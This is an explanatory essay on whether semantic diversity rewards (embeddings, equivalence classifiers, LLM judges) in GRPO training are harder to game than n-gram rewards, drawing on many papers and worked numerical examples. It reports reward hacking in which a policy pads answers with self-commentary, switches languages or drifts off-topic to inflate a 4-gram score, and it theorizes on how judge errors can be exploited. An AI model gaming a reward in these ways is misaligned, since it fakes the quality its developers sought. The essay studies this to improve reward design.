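# Can embedding and LLM-judge diversity rewards be gamed less easily than n-gram rewards?

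## How a diversity reward scores a group of answers

A diversity reward is a term in a language model's training signal that grows as an answer differs more from other answers to the same prompt. Developers add it during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each answer it produces for grading a rollout. Early diversity formulas counted new word sequences, which a model can supply by rewording. Newer ones measure distances between numerical representations of meaning, or use a second language model to decide whether two answers share an idea. A policy tends to drift towards the easiest way of raising its score, and it games the score when it raises it without producing the variety that the designer wanted.

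### Why reinforcement learning narrows a model

In tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the usual reward is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a teacher who gives full marks to every student with the right answer, regardless of method.

A reward that favors no method over another still changes the mix of methods a model uses. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe a feedback loop: a solution with a small early lead appears in more rollouts, so training reinforces it more often and it becomes more common still. A solution that has become rare almost never appears in a rollout, so training almost never reinforces it, and the loss is hard to reverse. To measure the effect, they built ModeBench, a set of puzzles in which a program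 checks each answer and identifies which of the valid solutions it is. Training reduced the variety of correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the Python puzzles, the number of test problems the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

Frontier models are narrow too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol coloured graphs correctly in all 1,024 attempts at one difficulty level, and 95.1% of the pairs of correct answers to the same problem were the same colouring. (That measurement has no "before training" to compare with, so it shows concentration without showing that reinforcement learning caused it.)

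A policy whose answers narrow because it moves probability from wrong answers to right ones has improved. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) uses "collapse" only for a shift towards substantially fewer distinct correct solutions. The paper calculates an "effective number" of solutions, which is the exponential of the entropy. Four equally likely methods have an effective number of 4, but if one method has 97% of the probability and the other three have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2.

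The loss of diversity shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. During training, pass@1 rises while pass@k for large k falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains this pattern by the small number of rollouts each problem gets. With so few rollouts, a single observed success already puts a problem close to its ceiling for large k, but the updates keep adding probability to the solutions the policy favours.

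*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts distinct approaches more directly. A language model sorts the answers by approach, and the paper's measure, Cov@16, is the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct answers to one problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, Cov@16 fell from 2.30 to 1.79 after ordinary training for correctness.

### GRPO, step by step

Most of the methods that add a diversity reward build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of rollouts, often eight. A scoring rule gives each rollout a reward $r_i$. GRPO then subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

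$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The result is the rollout's advantage. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how far one step can move the policy. PPO, an older algorithm, trained a second network to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group average. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt because an answer's value is entirely relative to its peers. Some variants don't divide by the standard deviation, because doing so magnifies tiny differences when rewards are noisy and close together.

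If the reward measures only correctness and every rollout in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Adding a diversity score makes that score the only source of differences in reward between the rollouts, so the policy is trained only to raise it. The pressure to exploit the scorer is therefore probably least diluted by the correctness reward on problems the model has already mastered.

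### The scorers

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The simplest diversity score for rollout $i$ is the share of its 4-grams that no other rollout in the group contains:

$$D_i^{\text{4-gram}} = \frac{\text{distinct 4-grams that occur only in rollout } i}{\text{all 4-grams in rollout } i}$$

This version comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They compared it with their own method, Darling, and found that the policy gamed it.

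A sentence embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to a text, meant to place texts of similar meaning close together. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. With $e_i$ for the embedding of rollout $i$ and $N$ for the size of the group, the mean distance to the other rollouts is

$$D_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

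and the nearest-neighbour version keeps only the smallest distance, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$D_i^{\text{near}} = \min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-\cos(e_i,e_j)}{2}$$

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which presents the training method MoDA, uses the distance to the nearest neighbour because one outlier can keep the group's average distance high even when the other answers are similar. Other methods use the same distances differently. DRA-GRPO divides the correctness reward by one plus the rollout's summed similarity to the others. *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits a rollout with the diversity the group would lose without it, and adds that credit to the advantage. Some methods score the group as a whole, using the determinant of its similarity matrix.

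An equivalence classifier is a model trained on labelled pairs to say whether two answers are the same in substance. Darling's score is the share of the other rollouts that the classifier calls different:

$$D_i^{\text{class}} = \frac{\text{other rollouts that differ from } i}{N-1}$$

In the paper's example, four rollouts each tell a joke about programming, and two of the jokes rely on the double meaning of "bug". Those two score 2/3 each, and the other two score 3/3. The classifier for open-ended prompts learned from human labels. For mathematics, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model on labels from a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B, so embedding and LLM-judge scorers are less separate than their names suggest.

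An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the sorting itself. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, show the judge a problem together with all its rollouts, and the judge groups them by high-level strategy. A rollout in a cluster of size $n$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is $1/n$. Lee and colleagues tested both $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$ as a bonus for correct rollouts. Under $1/n$, the bonuses in each cluster sum to one regardless of its size, so the group's total bonus equals the number of clusters. Under $1/\sqrt{n}$, the total also rises when the rollouts are spread more evenly across the clusters.

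The effect of a diversity score also depends on how it is combined with the rest of the reward. Darling multiplies it by a quality score, so a wrong answer to a mathematics problem gets no reward for being unusual. Hu and colleagues instead compute the advantage first, then multiply it by a weight from the judge. When every rollout in a group is correct, the advantage is zero, so the judge has no effect on problems the policy has mastered.

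### One group, four answers

Take the equation $x^2-5x+6=0$, which Hu and colleagues use to separate a new method from a new presentation. Suppose a group holds four correct rollouts:

- The original applies the quadratic formula.
- The paraphrase applies the same formula in fresh words and a different layout.
- The padded answer repeats the original word for word, then appends a paragraph about sailing.
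- The factoring answer writes $(x-2)(x-3)=0$ and reads off the roots.

The following numbers are illustrative, not measurements. The original, the paraphrase and the factoring answer have 40 4-grams each, of which 0, 34 and 30, respectively, appear in no other answer in the group. The padded answer has 80, of which 40 appear in no other answer. The cosine distance is 0.06 between the original and the paraphrase, 0.12 between the original and the factoring answer, and 0.14 between the paraphrase and the factoring answer. The padded answer is 0.30 from the original, 0.32 from the paraphrase and 0.34 from the factoring answer. The example also assumes that the classifier and the judge make no mistakes.

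| Rollout | 4-gram share | Mean cosine distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Classifier share | Judge, 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Padded | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Factoring | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group average | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The 4-gram share ranks the paraphrase first, ahead of the factoring answer, which is the only one with a new method. It gives the original zero because the padded answer contains all of its text. Both embedding scores mostly stop rewarding the paraphrase, but they rank the padded answer first. Switching from the mean to the nearest neighbour lowers the scores of both the original and its paraphrase, as intended, but widens the padded answer's lead over the factoring answer from 1.6 times to 2.5 times. Only the classifier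 and the judge single out the factoring answer.

All four rollouts in the table are correct, so if GRPO multiplies the correctness reward by the diversity score and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, each rollout's advantage is its diversity score minus the column average. Under mean cosine distance, the padded answer gets about +0.11 and the factoring answer about −0.01. Training would make factoring slightly less likely, because the paragraph about sailing raises the average that is subtracted from every answer's score.

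The embedding numbers were chosen on the assumption that an irrelevant paragraph moves the vector further than a change of method does. How often real embedding models behave this way has to be measured, but this general kind of error does occur. Lee and colleagues show three solutions to one problem, two of which use the discriminant and differ only in local algebra. Cosine distance and n-gram distance are both larger between those two than between a pair with different methods and similar notation.

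The classifier and judge columns, by contrast, favor those methods because they assume perfect verdicts. If the judge mistakes the padded answer for a separate approach, the scores become 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1, and padding earns as much as a new method. An embedding score gives partial credit for small differences between answers, so a policy can raise it gradually. With a yes-or-no verdict, the reward may not increase at all until a rollout happens to be judged a separate approach, and that rollout then gets full credit.

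The two columns match only because of the cluster sizes here. For a rollout in a cluster of size $n$, the classifier share is $(N-n)/(N-1)$. In a group of eight with a cluster of four, that gives 0.57, while the judge formula, $1/n$, gives 0.25. A rollout alone in its cluster scores 1 under both, so leaving a mid-sized cluster raises a rollout's score much more under the judge formula, whether it does so by having a new idea or by confusing the judge.

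### A good score can still fail to reach the policy

GRPO itself weakens a diversity reward, whatever the scorer. A rollout that moves away from the rest raises their distances along with its own, and so raises the group average that GRPO subtracts. With two rollouts the cancellation is total: both receive the same distance, and subtracting the mean removes it. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that a symmetric pairwise bonus keeps only

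$$\frac{N-2}{2(N-1)}$$

of its proper weight in a group of $N$. That is zero for two rollouts, a third for four and 3/7 for eight, and it never reaches one half.

They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model with the reward quality × (1 + 2 × mean embedding distance), then counted distinct answers among ten samples per prompt. The untrained model averaged 4.33. GRPO reduced this to 2.65 with two rollouts per prompt and 3.51 with eight. When they instead credited each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward, a correction they call Team-GRPO, the count was about 4.55 at both group sizes. The scorer and the reward were the same throughout. So when a policy loses diversity under a diversity reward, the scorer is only one possible cause, and showing that the policy gamed the reward requires evidence that the score rose while real variety did not.

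### Wording, content and approach

What counts as real variety depends on the designer's goal. The designer may want different wording for the same meaning, different content (another shop, another plot, another valid colouring of a graph), or a different method, which may well arrive at the same result.

For mathematics, Lee and colleagues call two approaches different when they differ meaningfully in technique, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint (for example, coordinates versus classical geometry). Differences in wording, notation, formatting and layout are superficial and don't count. People can apply this definition, but not perfectly. Pairs of annotators agreed on 80% of 80 solution pairs, with 91% agreement in algebra and 67% in both geometry and counting problems.

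The judge prompt in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) similarly does not count differences in wording, variable names or extra explanation, or "different final answers from the same method". The last exclusion makes sense for a proof but not for the prompt "Name a shade of blue", where the response is only a final answer. ModeBench contains both kinds of task. Solutions to its number puzzles are different routes to one answer, while solutions to its graph-colouring tasks are different answers.

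In fiction, a diversity reward should also count differences in manner. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses an LLM judge to reward variation in genre, style and tone, whereas a mathematics judge should ignore manner. Some cases are arguable even within one task. When asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, a Darling-trained model named Bellroy in two of four answers, with different reasons each time. Li and colleagues count those two answers as meaningfully distinct, but a shopper who wanted four shops would count only three different answers.

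The paraphrase in the example is a success if the designer wanted new wording, but an exploit if the designer wanted new approaches. The paragraph about sailing is topic drift, which increases distance by adding content the prompt did not ask for, and probably no designer would want it.

Researchers who train on these scores have reached different conclusions. Li and colleagues' results support the view that semantic scores are a real improvement, because a learned measure of meaning does not reward mere rewording and leaves the policy with more useful variety. Lee and colleagues' results support the view that a better scorer only changes the exploit, from phrasing that inflates a formula to distinctions that only the judge used in training recognises. The design of *Forty Shades of Blue* reflects the view that the safeguards around the score matter most. It gives diversity credit only to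 answers that clear a quality threshold, and it penalises excess length, switched languages and broken formatting.

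## The case that semantic scores are a real improvement

An n-gram score rewards rewording because it compares only strings, and changing the length of the n-grams doesn't fix that. A classifier can learn from human judgments of sameness, including pairs of differently worded answers labeled "same". Rewarding a paraphrase is then a classification error, which better labels or a larger model can make less frequent.

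Suppose a classifier wrongly labels one in five same-idea pairs as different. In a group of eight rollouts that all share one idea, each rollout would then have an expected diversity score of 0.2, whereas thorough rewording would bring the score close to 1 under the 4-gram share. But training may move the policy towards the answers that the classifier mislabels, so the error rate on ordinary text can understate the error rate on the text that the policy ends up producing. The case for semantic scores therefore depends mainly on what happened when researchers trained on both kinds of score.

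### Where the human labels came from

The labels used in the main experiment come from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that different people would answer differently, such as "Tell me a riddle". The researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt from 20 language models. They count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as a new answer.

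To apply this definition automatically, they labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 of them. On the other 100 pairs, the classifier matched the human label 79% of the time, according to the main text (an appendix gives 71%). It matched the labels better than BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. The benchmark sorts a model's ten answers one at a time, placing each in the first class whose sampled member the classifier labels as equivalent, or in a new class if there is none. The number of classes is the number of distinct answers.

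By this count, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers out of ten. Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, had the highest count, 6.74, but its answers were poor enough that it scored below GPT-4o on the benchmark's combined measure of novelty and quality. A count of distinct answers therefore needs to be used together with a measure of quality.

"Human judgments" is also too broad a term for the labels. The paper's list of contributions names one author as responsible for the labelling, so the classifier probably learned something close to one reader's sense of what counts as the same.

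### Training on each score

Li and colleagues used the same labels for Darling's reward on open-ended prompts. The original classifier could process only 512 tokens, so they trained a new one, based on ModernBERT, that can process 8,192. The new classifier matched 78% of the held-out labels.

For open-ended tasks, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The policy produced eight rollouts per prompt, and a separate reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored their quality. In the most important comparison here, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model with the 4-gram share in place of the classifier and kept the rest of the method the same.

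The two runs produced answers of similar quality. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with GPT-4-turbo's, the 4-gram run had a length-adjusted win rate of 53.8% and the classifier run 55.2%. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the 4-gram run scored slightly higher, at 71.9% to 68.8%, but the error ranges overlapped. The classifier run's answers were more varied, with an average of 5.49 distinct answers on NoveltyBench, compared with 3.59 for the 4-gram run and 5.28 for the model before training.

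Both of those runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues also tried each reward with the division, and the distinct counts show that this choice mattered about as much as the scorer:

| Reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × 4-gram share | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × classifier share | 3.35 | 5.49 |

The classifier beats the 4-gram share in both columns, by 0.56 with the division and by 1.90 without it. A run that uses the classifier with the division ends up less varied than one that uses the 4-gram share without it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the division's tendency to magnify noise. So a developer who swaps an n-gram formula for a classifier and changes nothing else may see only a small part of the improvement.

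Li and colleagues found that training on the classifier produced at least as much variety of wording as training on the 4-gram score itself. In the benchmark answers, 96.0% of 4-grams were distinct after training on the classifier, compared with 95.6% after training on the 4-gram score. This is because answers with different content usually have different wording as well. Rewarding varied wording was only partly effective at producing varied content.

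### How far to trust the distinct count

The classifier run's 5.49 may be inflated. Darling's reward classifier and the NoveltyBench classifier are different networks, but they learned from the same human labels, so they probably share some mistakes. A policy that learned to exploit those mistakes would raise both its reward and its benchmark score. The 4-gram run doesn't have this problem because its reward didn't come from a classifier trained on those labels.

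The 4-gram result is also better than it first appears, because the 4-gram reward raised the distinct count from 2.28 to 3.59 without using the labels. That is fairly clean evidence that an n-gram score can produce some variety of content in open-ended writing, even though it also rewards paraphrase.

The sample answers contain both real variety and something closer to padding. When Li and colleagues asked for a number between 1 and 100, the untrained 70-billion-parameter model picked 53 all four times. The Darling version picked 53, 73, 67 and 53, which is a real gain. It also gave a different explanation of how it chose each number, and in three of the four the stated method was a pseudorandom number generator. When asked for a random animal, the untrained model always chose the quokka. The trained one chose an axolotl, two quokkas and a narwhal, and added different facts to each quokka.

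New explanations of a repeated choice arguably count as variety under the NoveltyBench definition, since a reader might benefit from a second set of facts about quokkas. But nobody had asked for those facts, and the user in the leather-wallet example explicitly said they didn't want to hear the reasoning, yet the model gave reasons in all four answers. The classifier may have rewarded this apparent topic drift.

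The examples don't prove that the diversity reward was responsible, though, because they compare the Darling model with the untrained one, and the quality reward alone might have taught the model to explain its answers. Proving it would require the quality-only run's answers to the same prompts. A stricter benchmark that extracts only the number or animal from each answer would also help.

### How the policy gamed the 4-gram score

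Mathematics is a cleaner test because a program can check the final answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem and correctness as the quality score. For the smaller model, they again replaced the classifier with the 4-gram share.

The policy often gamed the 4-gram score by writing in another language or by commenting on the problem. In the excerpt that Li and colleagues print, the model gives its final answer, 8, and then adds sections on which parts were tough, what it learned and what similar problems might look like. It ends by rating the problem's difficulty for a school competition.

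This works because the score is the fraction of a solution's 4-grams that appear in no other rollout. Suppose a solution has 200 4-grams and half of them are unique, so its score is 0.50. If the policy appends 200 more 4-grams of musing, all of them unique, the score rises to 300/400, or 0.75. The musing comes after the final answer, so the answer stays correct and the quality score stays at one. Switching languages raises the score even more directly, because a solution in Chinese shares almost no word sequences with seven in English, even if every step is the same.

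Critics of n-gram scores usually have paraphrase in mind, and neither trick quite fits that description. A model can reword a derivation only so far, because the equations have to stay roughly the same, but remarks about its own performance have no such limit. A classifier that actually compares solution strategies would not reward either trick. Li and colleagues report the exploit in the 4-gram run, without saying how often it occurred, and describe no similar behavior in the classifier run.

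### Mathematics results that the scorer cannot grade

Accuracy on four sets of competition problems supports the classifier. Pass@1 and pass@128 don't depend on how similar responses are judged to be, so a policy can't raise them by gaming the diversity scorer. The averages below weight the four sets equally, even though OlympiadBench is by far the largest.

| Reward for Qwen3-4B-Base | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@128 |
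|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 23.40 | 53.42 | 42.27 | 70.37 |
| Correctness × 4-gram share | 22.49 | 54.46 | 40.03 | 67.47 |
| Correctness × classifier share | 26.91 | 61.04 | 45.53 | 74.41 |

The drop in average pass@1 from 23.40 to 22.49 would be weak evidence on its own, because three of the four sets have only 30 problems each. But the 4-gram reward also lowered both measures on OlympiadBench, which has 675 problems. Of the three trained models, only the one with the classifier reward ended with a higher pass@128 on OlympiadBench than the 71.11 the model scored before training.

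A higher pass@128 can simply mean that the model has become better at each attempt. The results on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, help separate that effect from a wider search. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reward hardly changed pass@1 (19.5 against 20.1) but raised pass@128 from 53.3 to 62.3. With the 14-billion-parameter model, pass@1 went from 25.9 to 26.5 and pass@128 from 60.6 to 71.3. A wider search would produce this pattern, but each gain in pass@128 amounts to about three problems, so the evidence is only suggestive.

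These results are the best evidence for semantic scores in Li and colleagues' work. They show that the classifier reward helped in a way that the 4-gram reward did not. They don't show how many different methods the model used. A model can reach more correct answers by varying its steps within one method, and some of the variation that the classifier rewarded may have served no purpose.

### Do semantic scores agree with people?

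Tests on fixed text are less direct evidence about gaming, because no policy is trying to exploit the scorer, but their results are easier to interpret. The best-known early test is in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020). It asked crowd workers to write five responses to a prompt with content as different as possible. The workers then picked one of their responses and rephrased it five times, keeping the meaning. The second set is a human version of the paraphrase exploit, so a good diversity score should rank it below the first.

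The n-gram scores did this badly. With the best possible cut-off, the share of distinct n-grams identified the type of set 67% of the time for replies to online comments and 68% for completions of a three-word prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. Cosine distance between sentence embeddings reached 79% and 81%, and human raters reached 81% and 89%. All three did better on story endings, at 77%, 90% and 95% respectively. Tevet and Berant also built a harder collection, designed so that n-gram scores carried no information. Embedding distance still worked on it, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

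Those were the embedding models available in 2020. In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) used another part of the same data, in which people had rated the diversity of sets of ten machine-written responses. They tested five embedding models, including two recent ones from the Qwen3 family, and four ways of turning embeddings into a diversity score. One was their own method, also called PLDiv. Its basic form adds up the squared lengths of the links in the shortest network that joins all the embeddings, then divides the total by four.

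They found that the human ratings of story endings depended heavily on plain repetition. Of 203 sets, 118 contained the same response word for word at least twice, and the number of different responses in a set had a correlation of 0.82 with the human rating. It takes no understanding of meaning to notice an exact copy. When Ba and colleagues kept only the 85 sets without copies, the correlations between embedding scores and human ratings lay between 0.53 and 0.63. For PLDiv the Qwen3 models reached 0.61 and 0.63, and the three older models 0.55 to 0.59. Newer embeddings helped, but only a little, and even the best combination accounts for about 39% of the variation in the ratings. (Human ratings are noisy, so no score could reach 100%.)

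A second experiment by Ba and colleagues is closer to what a mathematics reward has to do. They took 90 problems, nearly all from OlympiadBench, each with two correct solutions from different models. They then replaced the steps of the second solution, a quarter at a time, with paraphrases of steps from the first, until both solutions gave the same reasoning in different words. A useful diversity score should fall as this happens. But the share of distinct words rose in 52 of the 90 problems, and the share of distinct word pairs fell in only 53. The four embedding scores fell in 85 to 88.

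However, losing the second solution lowered the embedding score by only 0.7% to 9% on average, perhaps partly because the distances also included fixed links between consecutive steps. The score from a version of PLDiv that detects loops, which form when two routes leave the same question and meet at the same answer, fell by 60%. In training, the size of the fall matters as well as its direction, because a reward that barely changes when a method disappears does little to keep the policy using that method.

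Embedding scores can also handle bad text much better than n-gram scores. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) compared scores on sets of short sentences, using GPT-4o ratings that agreed with human annotators about 81% of the time. For fluent sentences from GPT-4-turbo, self-BLEU, a standard n-gram score, identified the more diverse of two sets 73.5% of the time, and the best embedding score did so 80.2% of the time. For nonsensical or scrambled sentences, the figures were 27.6% and 81.1%. Embeddings therefore appear to have a large advantage on the kind of text that reward hacking might produce.

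But each of those comparisons was between two sets of the same quality. When the quality differed, embeddings were also biased, in favor of the worse text. Average embedding distance was 26.8 for ordinary sentences and more than half again as high, 42.0, for grammatical nonsense. Paraphrasing lowered the score, as it should. Training on raw embedding distance would therefore give a policy less incentive to reword its answers but more incentive to produce nonsense, unless some other part of the reward prevented it.

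### A classifier is a third kind of scorer

Much of the evidence about fixed text concerns embedding distance, but the training result concerns an equivalence classifier. Darling's classifier for open-ended prompts processes both answers together, so it can learn to compare one shop's name with another's. An embedding model compresses each answer into a vector before the two are compared, so the comparison misses any detail the vectors leave out.

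Darling's classifier is a small trained model rather than a prompted judge. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-mini whether pairs of answers were equivalent, and both matched the human labels less often than the small trained classifiers did. Those two models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, Darling's success is not evidence that prompting a strong model to judge novelty would work as well.

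The mathematics classifier complicates the case further because Llama-3.3-70B, not people, labelled whether two solutions use different strategies. The classifier matched 89% of 200 held-out labels, but Llama produced those too, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement with mathematicians. The independent evidence therefore comes from the mathematics runs, while the argument from human labels applies only to the open-ended runs, where the distinct count is partly circular.

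Those labels were also looser than the word "strategy" suggests. Llama was prompted to mark two solutions that shared a general approach as different if they differed in intermediate steps or manipulations crucial to the solution. A policy can therefore satisfy the rule by rearranging its algebra.

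## The case that a better scorer only moves the exploit

The loose labels behind Darling's mathematics classifier show how an exploit could survive a change of scorer. The general argument splits a rollout's diversity score $S$ into the answer's true difference from the others, $V$, and the scorer's error, $E$:

$$S = V + E$$

The update responds only to the total reward, which is the sum of real difference and scorer error. A paraphrase that gains 0.3 through error gets the same reinforcement as a new method that gains 0.3 through real difference, so the policy drifts towards whichever part is easier to raise. A better scorer closes the known exploit by making smaller errors on the text its developers tested, but training then moves the policy towards text that still produces large positive errors.

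### Selecting on a score also selects its errors

Suppose a developer samples 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, which is simpler than training but applies the same kind of pressure. If $V$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected true difference of an answer with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \bigl(s-\mathbb{E}[S]\bigr)\,\frac{\text{var}(V)}{\text{var}(V)+\text{var}(E)}$$

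Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to explain why optimizing an imperfect reward gives less than the score promises. The fraction is the true share of the selected gain. The highest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so with a true variance of 1 the gains are:

| Error variance | Correlation of score with true difference | Gain in score | True part | Error part |
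|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

The noisiest scorer shows the largest gain in score and gives the smallest gain in real difference. But this model supports better scorers more than it undermines them, because cutting the error variance from 4 to 1 raises the true gain by 58%. Searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 also raises the true gain, from 1.77 to 2.72 for the better scorer and from 1.12 to 1.72 for the worse one. Errors of this kind waste effort but don't make the result worse than no selection.

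Some real reward models behave roughly like this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then used them to choose among 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gain, as graded by the large model, grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula alone, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy.

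### Agreement on ordinary text can hide the errors that matter

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as they optimized harder against a reward model, its score kept rising, but the score from the "gold" model that stood in for human judgment rose and then fell. This pattern cannot occur under the independent normal model.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes two of its mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes beyond the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward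 model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability before optimization | True acceptability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88, which would look excellent in a validation test, and average acceptability is 0.74. Keeping the highest-reward output of eight raises average acceptability to 0.82, because the exploit is usually absent and a good output gets the highest reward. Keeping the highest-reward output of 100 lowers it to 0.47, because the exploit is present 87% of the time.

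A test on 100 ordinary answers would contain about two of these exploits, and a scorer that misjudged both could still agree with people on the other 98. But when selection is strong, the outcome depends almost entirely on answers like those two. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that when a developer keeps the best of 64 answers, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

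They also prove that normally distributed errors can do harm if their size depends on the answer's true value. If the errors vary most among poor answers, the very highest scores belong mainly to poor answers, and selecting by score can be worse than choosing at random. In one simulation of this failure, the scorer still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

Diversity scorers may well have this kind of error. An answer that really uses a new method should score high however the policy writes it up. But the score of an answer with no new idea may vary a great deal depending on whether the policy shortens, pads, translates or reorganizes it. This is a conjecture, and nobody appears to have measured it directly.

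The failure is also less common than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. The answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, and all six involved writing code. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as a test aimed at the top scores at predicting which combinations would fail. Good agreement with people is therefore informative, at least when the answers come from a fixed model. Training is a harder test, because the policy can learn to produce a rare kind of answer often.

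### Heavy-tailed errors and KL penalties

Developers often limit this movement with a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained policy and the model it started from. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the trained policy's answers. Whether the penalty helps depends on how the scorer's extreme errors are distributed.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

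Suppose the original model's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A policy could raise the probability of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This would raise the average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.013. If scores instead followed a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 1 would require a KL divergence of at least 0.5. In the heavy-tailed case, 99.9% of the policy's answers are distributed as before, so the average true value could stay almost the same.

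In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers more heavily. In the example just given, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the reward a policy can gain from heavy tails.

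When a scorer's errors are independent of the true value, the result of selection depends largely on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. Gui and colleagues show that if true value is bounded and errors are normal, picking the highest-scoring answer keeps improving the result as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, the improvement levels off. With heavier tails, the selected answer eventually becomes no better on average than a random one.

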